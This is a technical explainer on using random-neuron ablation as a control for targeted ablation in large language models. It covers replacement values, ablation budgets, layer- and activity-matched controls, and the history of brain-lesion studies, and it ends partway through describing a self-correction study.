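# Random-neuron ablation as a control for targeted ablation in large language models, and what it shows about localised knowledge

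## Neurons, ablation and why a control is needed

Random-neuron ablation is a control experiment in research on how large language models work. A researcher who suspects that certain neurons carry a fact, a skill or a behaviour switches them off and measures what the model can no longer do. The researcher then repeats the test with the same number of neurons picked at random. Comparing the results lets the researcher roughly estimate how much of the damage comes from the choice of neurons and how much from removing that many neurons at all. The comparison is older than language models, as physiologists who cut away parts of animal brains to look for memories ran into the same problem.

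### What one neuron adds

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers in order to predict the next token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, write the feed-forward block as two steps:

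h = σ(Wx)

o = Vh

Here x is the incoming vector, W and V are matrices of learned weights, and σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero). The list h holds the hidden activations, and o is the output, which the layer adds to the token's vector. A *neuron* is one hidden unit of this block, and its activation is one entry of h. Multiplying V by h amounts to adding up the columns of V, each weighted by one activation, so the output is also

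o = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

where vᵢ, the value vector of neuron i, is the i-th column of V. The value vectors stay the same whatever the text is. Only the weights h₁ to hₙ change with the input, and each is large when x resembles the pattern in the matching row of W. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the block as a memory on these grounds: the rows of W act as keys that match an input, and the columns of V are the values that a match retrieves.

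The hidden list is typically four times as long as the model's vectors, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers would then have 16,384 neurons in each layer and 524,288 altogether.

*Ablation* means replacing a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the input. The number written in its place is the *replacement value*, usually zero or the neuron's average activation over a body of text. Call it c. Ablating neuron i then changes the output of the block from o to

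o − (hᵢ − c)vᵢ

Setting c = 0 removes the whole term hᵢvᵢ from the sum. Setting c to the neuron's average activation leaves a constant multiple of vᵢ and removes only the part that varies with the text. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on some input and an average of 2, zero ablation removes 3vᵢ and mean ablation removes vᵢ. Zero ablation changes nothing if the neuron's activation on that input is already zero.

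The formula describes only one block. Every later layer receives the altered vector and may amplify the change or compensate for it, so researchers have to run an experiment to find out how ablation affects the model's answers.

### The terms of an ablation study

A targeted ablation study begins with a selection method, which scores neurons by how closely they seem to be related to a fact, skill or behaviour. The neurons it selects are the *targeted set*. The *budget* is how many neurons the researcher ablates, as a count or a share of all neurons.

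A *random control* ablates randomly drawn neurons, as many as are in the targeted set. A *matched control* is a random control whose neurons also match the targeted set in other properties, such as layer, activation size or weight size. Matching matters because selection methods tend to pick certain kinds of neuron, and a plain random draw from half a million neurons will mostly contain other kinds.

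The *targeted effect* is the change in the measured outcome after ablating the targeted set, and a *random effect* is the change after ablating a random set. Random effects usually differ from one set to another, and their distribution over many draws is the *null distribution*. It shows what effects to expect at this budget when the neurons are chosen at random.

*Specificity* is the degree to which ablation harms the target and spares everything else. Knowledge is *localised* if it depends on a small, identifiable set of neurons or weights. It is *distributed* if it depends on many, each contributing a little or duplicating others. These are the ends of a scale. Because "small" has no agreed meaning, a claim of localisation is not very informative unless it states the maximum size of the set.

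"Counterfactual ablation" is a common procedure that falls outside this definition of ablation. It gives a neuron the activation it would have had on an alternative input, so the replacement value carries information about the wrong input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly uses this method and calls it "not merely uninformative but actively misleading". It reduced accuracy more than zero or mean ablation did.

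### Three causes of the same drop

Suppose a researcher ablates 200 neurons that a selection method has linked to capital cities, and the model's accuracy on questions about capitals falls from 80% to 35%. The neurons may have stored the model's knowledge of capitals, but removing any part of a network may hurt it, and the fall has at least three possible causes. The invented figures below show what each would look like if the researcher also tested arithmetic and ablated 200 random neurons for comparison.

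| Cause of the drop (all figures invented) | Task | Intact | Targeted set ablated | Random set ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These neurons matter for this knowledge | Capitals | 80% | 35% | 78% |
| | Arithmetic | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| These neurons matter for everything | Capitals | 80% | 35% | 78% |
| | Arithmetic | 70% | 28% | 69% |
| Removing 200 neurons does harm wherever they lie | Capitals | 80% | 35% | 37% |
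| | Arithmetic | 70% | 30% | 31% |

Targeted ablation lowers the score on capitals by 45 points in every case, so this number alone cannot identify the cause. The random column shows whether the amount of damage could explain the loss. If random ablation lowers the score by 2 points and targeted ablation lowers it by 45, the number of neurons removed is not enough to explain the loss. The arithmetic rows show whether the targeted neurons are important to the model in general. If arithmetic survives, the whole model did not depend on them.

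Both comparisons are needed. A large gap between targeted and random ablation on capitals does not show that the targeted neurons are specific to capitals, because the capitals rows are the same for neurons that matter only for capitals and neurons that matter for everything.

Some neurons matter for everything a model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes small sets of neurons that, when masked together, cause a model's overall language ability to collapse, though masking any single neuron or smaller subset does not. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports a similar collapse from masking what it calls keystone neurons, but only limited harm from random ablation. If a method for selecting capital-city neurons happened to pick up a few neurons like these, ablating the targeted set would do more damage than the random control on questions about capitals, and on nearly any other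 test too.

Random removal can also lower performance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which are larger units than neurons. Removing five random heads lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 6% on average, with a standard deviation almost as large. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. Removing the five heads that the paper's method had selected for GSM8K lowered that score by about 41% and general performance by about 1%, a pattern similar to the top rows of the invented table. It also lowered the arithmetic score by about 60%, as might be expected of heads used for school mathematics. A researcher who had chosen arithmetic as the "unrelated" task would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

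In real results, the drop from targeted ablation usually combines general damage with damage specific to the chosen neurons. It is safer to report the drops from both targeted and random ablation than only the difference between them, because the two kinds of damage need not add in a network of nonlinear layers. If random ablation had lowered accuracy on capitals from 80% to 60%, subtracting those 20 points from the 45 lost under targeted ablation would leave 25, but crediting those 25 to the choice of neurons would assume that the damage adds.

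A researcher can also compare ablating the targeted neurons with ablating neurons selected for another task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that, in every domain tested in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ablating the neurons selected for that domain reduced accuracy more than ablating neurons selected for other domains. This is a harder test than a random draw in one respect, because the neurons in both sets were selected as important for some task.

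### Influence, need and storage

People often conclude more from a result than it supports, even when it passes both comparisons. "These neurons are responsible for the fact" can mean that the neurons influence the behaviour, that the behaviour needs them, or that they store the knowledge.

The weakest claim is influence, which means that changing the activations changes what the model does. Dai and colleagues, who introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for small sets of neurons tied to single facts, could raise the probability of "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" by amplifying these neurons' activations. This doesn't establish need, because amplifying neuron i adds more of vᵢ to the feed-forward sum. If vᵢ raises the score of "Dublin", the answer becomes more likely whether or not the model normally relies on that neuron to produce it.

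Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs particular neurons, meaning that it fails without them. Ablating these neurons should make the behaviour fail, but ablating a random set of the same size, which is the control for this test, should not.

Showing that a model needs these neurons to answer correctly doesn't show that their weights store the knowledge. A neuron might respond to the wording of a question about capitals and pass on a signal that later layers require. Ablating it would ruin the answers even if the names of the cities were stored elsewhere. A model can also store a fact in neurons it doesn't need. If it holds the fact in two places, ablating either copy alone may produce a null result, even though those neurons store the fact.

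Chang and colleagues tested storage directly by adding new knowledge to the models. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they fine-tuned a small random sample of value vectors, with all other weights frozen, until the model had memorised the sentence. Since they knew which weights had changed, they could check whether a selection method identified those weights.

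No such record exists for text that a model memorised in ordinary training, so the researchers had to rely on removing neurons instead. Ablating the 0.5% of neurons that their best method picked in the model Pythia-6.9B made it forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage on average. This is good evidence that the model needed those neurons to recall the passage. But all the methods they tried struggled to erase one passage without damaging the model's memory of others, so the neurons were not used only for that passage, and the experiment does not show exactly what they stored.

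### History: from brain lesions to image networks

Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz trained cats to escape from a puzzle box and then removed parts of their cortex. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, frontal lesions abolished the learned response and lesions elsewhere did not. But some of the cats with frontal damage quickly relearned it. Karl Lashley, who learned the surgery from Franz, later tested large numbers of rats in mazes. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that in some of these experiments the loss of memory was proportional to the extent of the injury and "within wide limits, independent of the location". Lashley varied the location of the lesions systematically rather than at random, but he was testing the same thing as a random control does, which is whether it matters which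 tissue is removed or only how much.

Lashley saw two possible explanations for the result. The cells that serve a habit might be scattered widely and evenly over the cortex, or there might be no specialised cells. Later psychologists added redundancy, the idea that the brain keeps each memory in several places. Much the same explanations are possible when targeted and random ablation do equal harm to a language model.

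The finding looks weaker on a closer reading of the data. *Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (Thomas, 1970) reanalysed Lashley's maze records by comparing rats with lesions of similar size in different places. Among rats that had lost between 11.6% and 14.9% of the cortex, five with damage to the parieto-occipital region, towards the back of the brain, made significantly more errors after surgery than before. Four with little or no damage there did not, although a test on so few animals would miss anything but a large difference. Size also mattered, since rats with lesions of under 5% in the same region showed no deficit. Still, holding the amount of damage roughly constant revealed an effect of location that the overall trend had hidden.

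The random control in its modern form appears in *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009). The researchers killed neurons in the lateral amygdala of mice, targeting those with raised levels of CREB, a protein that earlier work had linked to a neuron's recruitment into a fear memory. The mice no longer expressed the memory. Killing a similar portion of random neurons in the same region did not have this effect.

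Psychologists had already simulated brain damage in artificial networks. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) traces the approach to a surge of interest in the 1980s and 1990s. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) then used random removal to measure how much a network depends on its units in general, without targeting a particular set. The researchers set more and more units of an image-recognition network to zero, repeated this in ten random orders, and plotted accuracy against the number of units removed. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones.

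Morcos and colleagues also found that units that respond mainly to one class of image matter no more than others. In a small network for recognising digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. They concluded that studying highly selective units might mislead researchers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong outcome to measure. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered a scene-recognition network's accuracy over all 365 classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing the five most important units for a class cut accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten cut it by more than 40%, while removing random units made a negligible difference. Some of that gap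 comes from how the units were chosen, though. The search picked each unit because its removal lowered accuracy on that class the most, which will beat a random draw in almost any network whose units are not all alike.

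## Choosing the unit, the number removed and the replacement value

Before drawing any random sets, a researcher has to decide what counts as one neuron, how many to ablate and what value will replace their activations. Each choice changes how much damage random ablation does, and therefore how much damage targeted ablation has to exceed.

### What counts as a neuron

Studies that ablate "0.1% of neurons" may remove very different things. The table applies three definitions of "neuron" in use to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 hidden units in each feed-forward block, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The residual stream in the last row is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

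| What counts as a neuron | Total in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% of the total | What zeroing one removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit of an MLP block | 458,752 | 459 | One term hᵢvᵢ in one block's output |
| Row or column of any projection matrix | 1,245,184 | 1,245 | One channel of an attention or feed-forward matrix |
| Dimension of the residual stream after each layer | 131,072 | 131 | One coordinate of everything written up to that layer |

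The broad count in the middle row comes from *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. The total is consistent with counting each hidden unit twice, once for each of two feed-forward matrices, and adding 10,240 attention channels per layer. About a quarter of a random draw from this pool would then be attention channels. If a researcher targeted only MLP neurons but drew the random sets from the whole pool, the targeted and random sets would differ in unit type as well as in selection method.

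Zeroing a random residual-stream dimension probably does more harm than zeroing a random hidden unit, because it removes what every earlier layer has added to that dimension.

The "activation of a hidden unit" can be ambiguous in models with gated feed-forward blocks, such as Llama 3 and many other recent models. Each hidden value in these blocks is the product of two numbers, a gate σ(W_gate x) and a second projection W_up x. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, call the gate alone the activation. This makes no difference to zero ablation, because the product is zero if either factor is. But if the gate is set to its average, the hidden value still varies with the text through W_up x, so this isn't ablation by the definition used here.

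### Why one budget can mislead

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for the residual-stream dimensions that seven language models use for grammar. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and used half of the pairs to find the units whose activation size differed most between the two sentences. They then ablated those units and measured the share of the remaining pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. As a control, they ablated the same number of random units, with four random seeds.

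| Units ablated | Replacement value | Targeted drop (points) | Random drop (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

With 0.5% of units ablated, the targeted effect is more than five times the random effect. With 5% ablated, it is only 1.2 times as large. A researcher who tested only 5% might conclude that grammar is spread thinly over the whole model, while one who tested only 0.5% might call it strongly localised, even though the models and the ranking of units are the same.

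The two effects should converge as more units are removed, for three reasons. A larger targeted set includes lower-ranked units, which matter less for the phenomenon. Guessing would score 50% on this test, so accuracy is unlikely to fall much below that. General damage can also grow faster than the number of units removed. Increasing the random units fivefold, from 1% to 5%, increased the random effect more than sevenfold, so a random effect measured at one budget can't safely be scaled to another.

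The number of neurons removed can also be too small to show any effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) studied the multilingual model M-BERT, treating each of the 768 dimensions of a word's vector as a neuron. In most of their tests, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the error rate. A study that removed only 100 would therefore have found no effect for any set. Zeroing 600 to 700 badly damaged the model, which then made many errors, mostly by predicting nonsensical punctuation.

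Testing several ablation budgets avoids most of the problems of relying on one. The researcher ablates targeted and random sets at, say, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3% of neurons and plots both effects on the same axes. The plot shows where each type of ablation begins to reduce performance, and whether there is a range in which only targeted ablation does. Picking the budget with the widest gap after seeing the plot would exaggerate the result, so a study that needs to report a single budget should choose it using separate data.

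### Six replacement rules

In the formulas below, hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, and D is a body of text. M(x) is the intact model's prediction, and M(x; a) is the prediction when neuron i's activation is fixed at a. L measures how far apart two predictions are.

| Rule | Replacement value | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | c = 0 | Zero is a neutral value for this neuron |
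| Mean | c = average of hᵢ(x′) over all x′ in D | Later layers can cope with the average, and D is typical text |
| Resampled | c = hᵢ(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | A value taken from an unrelated text does not mislead later layers |
| Counterfactual | c = hᵢ(π(x)), where π(x) is a contrasting version of x | π(x) differs from x only in the information under study |
| Optimal | c = the a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over D | There is enough data to find the least harmful constant |
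| Peak | c = y + ε/2, where y to y + ε is the fullest bin in a histogram of hᵢ over D | The neuron has one resting value |

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on 80% of tokens and 7 on the other 20%. Its mean activation is 3, and the peak of its distribution is about 2. On an ordinary token, peak ablation changes almost nothing, zero ablation subtracts 2vᵢ, and mean ablation adds vᵢ because it sets the activation to 3, a value the neuron never normally takes. Resampling usually sets the activation to 2, but on one token in five it sets it to 7, and later layers may then respond as if the text contained something it doesn't.

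Zero is the easiest replacement value to use, and it may be a good choice for a neuron that is inactive on most text. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's components in general, so it repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

Descriptions of mean ablation usually don't give enough detail about how the mean was computed. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced every ablated unit's value with a single average over all units in all layers. Other researchers give each unit its own average. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which damages weights rather than activations, compared several kinds of average with zero. Replacing weights with the mean of the whole matrix changed the model's predictions by an amount that typically differed from the effect of zeroing by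 about 2%, compared with about 55% for column means.

### Deleting information and adding false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice of replacement value matters. Replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance by *deletion*, because later layers lose information about the input. It can also do so by what they call *spoofing*, in which the new value acts as false information. The value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the component was contributing.

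They propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's value with the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a. Zero ablation has a loss of g(0), and mean ablation has a loss of g at the component's mean value. Resampling picks values at random without regard to the current input, so its expected loss is an average of g over those values. None of these losses can be lower than g(a*). Because none of the replacement values depends on the input, all four methods delete the same information, and any loss above g(a*) must come from spoofing.

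Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2-small, on a task in which the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. They ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. This suggests that most of the damage from the usual replacement rules is spoofing. But these components are much larger than neurons, and ablating a single hidden unit that is normally close to zero may cause much less spoofing.

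On this task, ablation with the optimal constant did 88.9% as much damage as counterfactual ablation. The contrasting sentences replaced the original names with random ones, which mostly removes information. The contrasting inputs in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* have a different correct answer, so they also mislead the model, but the paper reports similar results with zero and mean ablation.

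Optimal ablation needs a separate training run for every random set, because the best constants depend on which components the researcher ablates together. Ablating 459 neurons also means fitting 459 constants, which might begin to encode the task if there is little data. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace which parts of a model perform a task, uses optimal ablation and guards against this by starting each constant at the mean, training for up to 1,000 steps, and stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. However, it minimises the loss on the task, whereas Li and Janson minimise the distance from the intact model's predictions. The *MIB* version could therefore find constants that improve the model's performance on the task, even though the ablation is meant to measure damage.

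### How much the rule changes the random effect

The most direct comparison comes from *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, which had no targeted set. They removed random neurons from OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B in steps of 10% until none were left, using three random seeds. The neurons were the values inside attention blocks just before the output projection, not MLP neurons. The paper proposes peak ablation and compares it with mean ablation, zero ablation and three kinds of resampling, which took activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text. The table shows how often the model's top prediction for the next token was right.

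| Replacement value | OPT-1.3B, 50% removed | Mistral-7B, 50% removed | OPT-1.3B, 90% removed | Mistral-7B, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Resampled (range of three kinds) | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% | 5.6–7.4% | 1.0–7.4% |

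Peak ablation did the least damage, with mean and zero ablation close behind, and resampling did by far the most. Removing a random half of Mistral-7B's neurons had an effect of about 9 points under peak ablation and between 33 and 42 under resampling. The order of peak, mean and zero ablation is less certain. With 50% of neurons removed from OPT-1.3B, the gap between peak and zero was about the size of the variation that Pochinkov and colleagues report for zero ablation, and in an image model the three methods did not differ significantly.

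They explain the closeness of the three by noting that most attention neurons have activations spread symmetrically around zero, so the mean, peak and zero nearly coincide. This may not hold for MLP neurons. The smallest share of neurons they remove, 10%, is also a hundred times the 0.1% that a targeted study might remove.

The replacement rule can change the random effect while barely changing the targeted one. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results, switching from zero to mean ablation at a budget of 1% raised the targeted drop only from 7.61 to 7.88 points, but the random drop from 1.68 to 5.82. Most of that rise probably comes from two of the seven models, GPT2-XL and Gemma-3-4B, because average activations in the other five were so close to zero that the two rules were almost the same. Checking the rule on the targeted set alone would have missed the rise. In *Compressed Sensing for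 Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, for instance, mean ablation of the selected heads lowered the school mathematics score by 36%, close to the 41% under zero ablation. This suggests that the choice of rule matters little for the selected heads, but random heads need the same check.

Mean ablation can also be erratic. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 18 kinds of reward model, which score a chatbot's replies for use in its training, from six base models and three sets of preferences. They then ablated the neurons with the highest average activation. After zero ablation, accuracy at picking the reply people preferred ranged from 48% to 68%. After mean ablation, it ranged from 7% to 79%, and the reported variance was larger in 17 of the 18 cases. Guessing would give about 50%, so lost information alone can't explain a score of 7%. The replacement either reversed the model's preferences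 or produced ties that counted as errors.

Tanwar and Atanasova chose zero ablation because it was more stable. Stability is a fair reason, but it doesn't show that zero is neutral, because a rule could add the same false information every time. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, also chose zero, partly because mean ablation often separated groups of heads only weakly in early tests. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal. Still, choosing a rule because it separates groups well is risky in a study with a random control, because that separation is the result the study is trying to measure.

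### When ablation does nothing but shifting does

Antverg and Belinkov tried another intervention on the same neurons. To change the gender of a Spanish word, they computed the average activations for words of each gender and moved the word's activations from one average towards the other:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ(mean of hᵢ for the new gender − mean of hᵢ for the old gender)

The multiplier αᵢ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked of the 768. Shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 made the model predict the wrong word 49% of the time, and in 37% of all cases it predicted the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced errors 1% of the time, and none of them were gender errors.

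Zero ablation tests whether the model needs a set of neurons, so a null result doesn't show that they have no connection with a property. The model could probably recover the gender from other neurons when these 50 were set to zero, but not when all 50 were shifted strongly towards the other gender. Shifting can therefore show an influence that zero ablation misses.

Shifting random neurons had little effect, but they were also shifted less than the 50 targeted neurons. The method that picked the targeted neurons ranks neurons by the difference between the two averages, and the shift is proportional to that same difference. A fairer control would shift random neurons by as much as the targeted ones.

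### What to fix in advance and report

A researcher should settle all three choices before looking at the gap between targeted and random effects, and report them in enough detail for others to repeat the ablation. For Llama-3.1-8B, an adequate description might read, "We ablated 459 of 458,752 MLP hidden units (0.1%), replacing each unit's product of gate and projection with its mean over 100,000 tokens of web text. We repeated this at four other budgets and with zero ablation." For resampling, the report should also say where the substitute texts came from and whether all ablated neurons took their values from the same text. For optimal ablation, it should give the training data and the loss.

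The random control must follow the same replacement rule as the targeted set, with its constants trained separately if the rule is optimal ablation. In the results from Kryvosheieva and colleagues, the gap at 1% was about 2 points when both sets were mean-ablated. It would have looked like 6 points if the random units had been set to zero instead.

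## Drawing random sets that match the targeted set

Drawing neurons uniformly at random gives a weak control because selection methods tend to favour certain layers and strongly active neurons.

The layer counts in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) show how much a targeted set and a uniform random set can differ in their spread across layers. The paper presents a method for finding neurons whose activations differ between languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method selected 2,972 neurons for single languages. Of these, 1,965 (66%) were in the last five of the 32 layers, and only 64 were in layers 4 to 13. A uniform random draw of the same size would have about 464 neurons in the last five layers and about 929 in layers 4 to 13.

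Most neurons are also fairly inactive. According to the same paper, a neuron's gate is positive on only about a quarter of tokens. On the rest it lies between 0 and about −0.28, the minimum of the function that produces it. Zeroing a random neuron therefore often removes very little. As an invented example, suppose a targeted neuron has an activation of 2 on 60% of tokens, a random one has an activation of 0.5 on 10% of tokens, and both are otherwise at zero. Ablation then removes an average of 1.2vᵢ per token for the targeted neuron and 0.05vᵢ for the random one. This 24-fold difference has nothing to do with the fact or skill under study.

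The table lists the properties that researchers have matched, with c as the replacement value and vᵢ as the value vector of neuron i.

| Property to match | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Location | Number of targeted neurons in each layer or module |
| Activity | Share of tokens on which the neuron is active, and its average activation |
| Weight size | Length of vᵢ, or the absolute size of each weight if the units are weights |
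| Displacement | Distance from the neuron's usual activation to c, in standard deviations |
| Size of the removed vector | Length of the sum of (hᵢ − c)vᵢ over all ablated neurons in a layer |

The controls below run roughly from loosest to strictest, but matching on one property doesn't guarantee a match on another. For example, a random set that matches the targeted set on weight size can still be much less active. Researchers can match on several properties at once.

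### Uniform draws

The simplest procedure is to list all the model's neurons, exclude the targeted ones, and draw k of the rest at random without replacement, where k is the number of targeted neurons. Recording the random seed lets others repeat the draw.

This control rules out the explanation that losing any k neurons would have done as much harm. It doesn't rule out explanations based on the targeted neurons' location, activity or weight size.

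A uniform control is still worth running alongside a stricter one, because comparing them shows how much the matched property matters. Suppose targeted ablation lowers accuracy by 40 points, a uniform control lowers it by 3, and a control with the same number of neurons in each layer as the targeted set lowers it by 35. Most of the drop would then come from the choice of layers, since ablating random neurons in those layers does nearly as much damage. A researcher who ran only the uniform control would have credited the selection method with finding special neurons.

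### The same number in each layer

To match on location, the researcher:

1. counts the targeted neurons in each layer;
2. draws the same number from that layer's other neurons;
3. combines the draws from all layers and ablates them together.

If the targeted set mixes several kinds of unit, such as MLP neurons and attention channels, the counts should match for each kind.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, used layer-matched random sets as their basic control. They asked language models that accept speech whether a person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. In the five models that did this reliably enough, they looked for MLP neurons that were active more often for one group of speakers than for the other. This gave 24 targeted sets, each containing 0.5% of a model's neurons, with half linked to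 the answer "healthy" and half to "impaired". For each targeted set, they drew 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer and set those neurons to zero. When they ablated the targeted neurons at only some positions in the prompt, they restricted the random sets in the same way.

Seven of the 24 targeted sets shifted the answers significantly more than their layer-matched controls, all in the expected direction. The four strongest changed the log-odds of "impaired" by between 1.6 and 2.6, which multiplies or divides the odds by at least 5. The random sets changed the log-odds by no more than 0.17 on average. In the model Kimi-Audio, ablating one targeted set turned 88% of the correct "healthy" answers into "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets.

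Layer matching rules out depth as the explanation, but the targeted neurons may still be unusually active. This is a particular problem in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of the small networks in a layer. One of the models in this study, Qwen3-Omni-30B, has 128 of these experts per layer and sends each token to 8. An average neuron's expert is therefore unused on about 94% of tokens, and the neuron may also be inactive on some of the rest. A random draw from a layer will often include neurons from experts that the prompts hardly use, which a selection method based on how often neurons are active will rarely choose.

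### Matching on activity

To match on activity as well, the researcher can:

1. run the intact model on a sample of text and record how often each neuron is active and its average activation;
2. sort the neurons of each layer into bins by these two numbers;
3. replace each targeted neuron with a random one from the same layer and bin;
4. check that the targeted and random sets have similar averages on both measures.

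Zhao and colleagues drew another 20 random sets for each of the eight targeted sets with the largest effects. The random sets matched the targeted neurons, layer by layer, on how often the gate was positive and on its average value. The matching ignored each speaker's group. In the table, positive numbers are shifts towards "impaired", so ablating neurons linked to "healthy" should give a positive one. To pass, a targeted set had to differ from its controls in the expected direction in both log-odds and probability.

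| Model and input | Answer the neurons are linked to | Targeted effect (log-odds) | Activity-matched effect (mean ± SD) | Passes against layer-matched sets | Passes against activity-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech and transcript | Healthy | +1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 | Yes | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech | Impaired | −2.51 | −0.27 ± 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech and transcript | Impaired | −2.63 | −0.64 ± 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
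| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | Healthy | +1.60 | +0.05 ± 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi-Audio, speech and transcript | Healthy | +1.46 | −0.05 ± 0.56 | Yes | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech and annotated transcript | Impaired | −1.35 | +0.10 ± 0.49 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech and transcript | Impaired | −0.83 | +1.60 ± 0.83 | Yes | No |
| Kimi-Audio, speech | Healthy | +0.79 | +0.15 ± 0.41 | No | No |

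Six of the seven targeted sets that passed the first test also passed the stricter one, but they stood out less clearly, mainly because the random effects varied more. Most of the average random effects stayed close to zero, but a single set of active neurons could change the answers substantially. For MiniCPM-o-4.5 with speech and a transcript, a random set one standard deviation below the mean would shift the log-odds by −1.50, more than half the targeted effect.

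The set that failed only the second test, the "impaired" neurons in Qwen3-Omni-30B, shows what a layer-matched control can miss. Ablating these neurons made the "impaired" answer less likely, as expected, and did so more than ablating layer-matched sets. But ablating equally active neurons shifted the answers about twice as much, in the opposite direction. A test for any difference between the targeted and equally active neurons would have counted this as a success, but the result can't support the claim that the targeted neurons had unusually strong control over the answer. It also shows that a matched control's average effect needn't be zero, even when ablation can move the measure in either direction.

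Activity matching doesn't control for what the neurons add to the model's running vector. Two equally active neurons can have value vectors of very different lengths. Zhao and colleagues conclude that six of the sets have more influence than equally active neurons, but they don't attribute the effect to the contrast between healthy and impaired speakers alone.

### A worked case: self-correction

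McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used a similar control on a rare behaviour. They asked Llama-3.3-70B ordinary questions while adding a vector for an unrelated concept to its activations, which pushed the answers off topic. Occasionally the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again. In 3.8% of responses, it restarted and gave a better answer than its first attempt.

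The units in this study are latents of a sparse autoencoder, not neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each latent has one of these directions, and its activation is the amount of that direction in the sum. Ablating a latent subtracts its activation times its direction, which has the same form as the term hᵢvᵢ that zero ablation removes for a neuron.

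McKenzie and colleagues selected 26 latents by comparing answers paired with their own questions and answers paired with the wrong ones. They built the control as follows:

1. They recorded how often every latent was active, and how strongly when it was, while the model answered without interference.
2. They drew three random sets of 26 latents that matched the targeted set on both measures.
3. They repeated the experiment with each random set ablated, using the same prompts and random seeds as for the targeted set.

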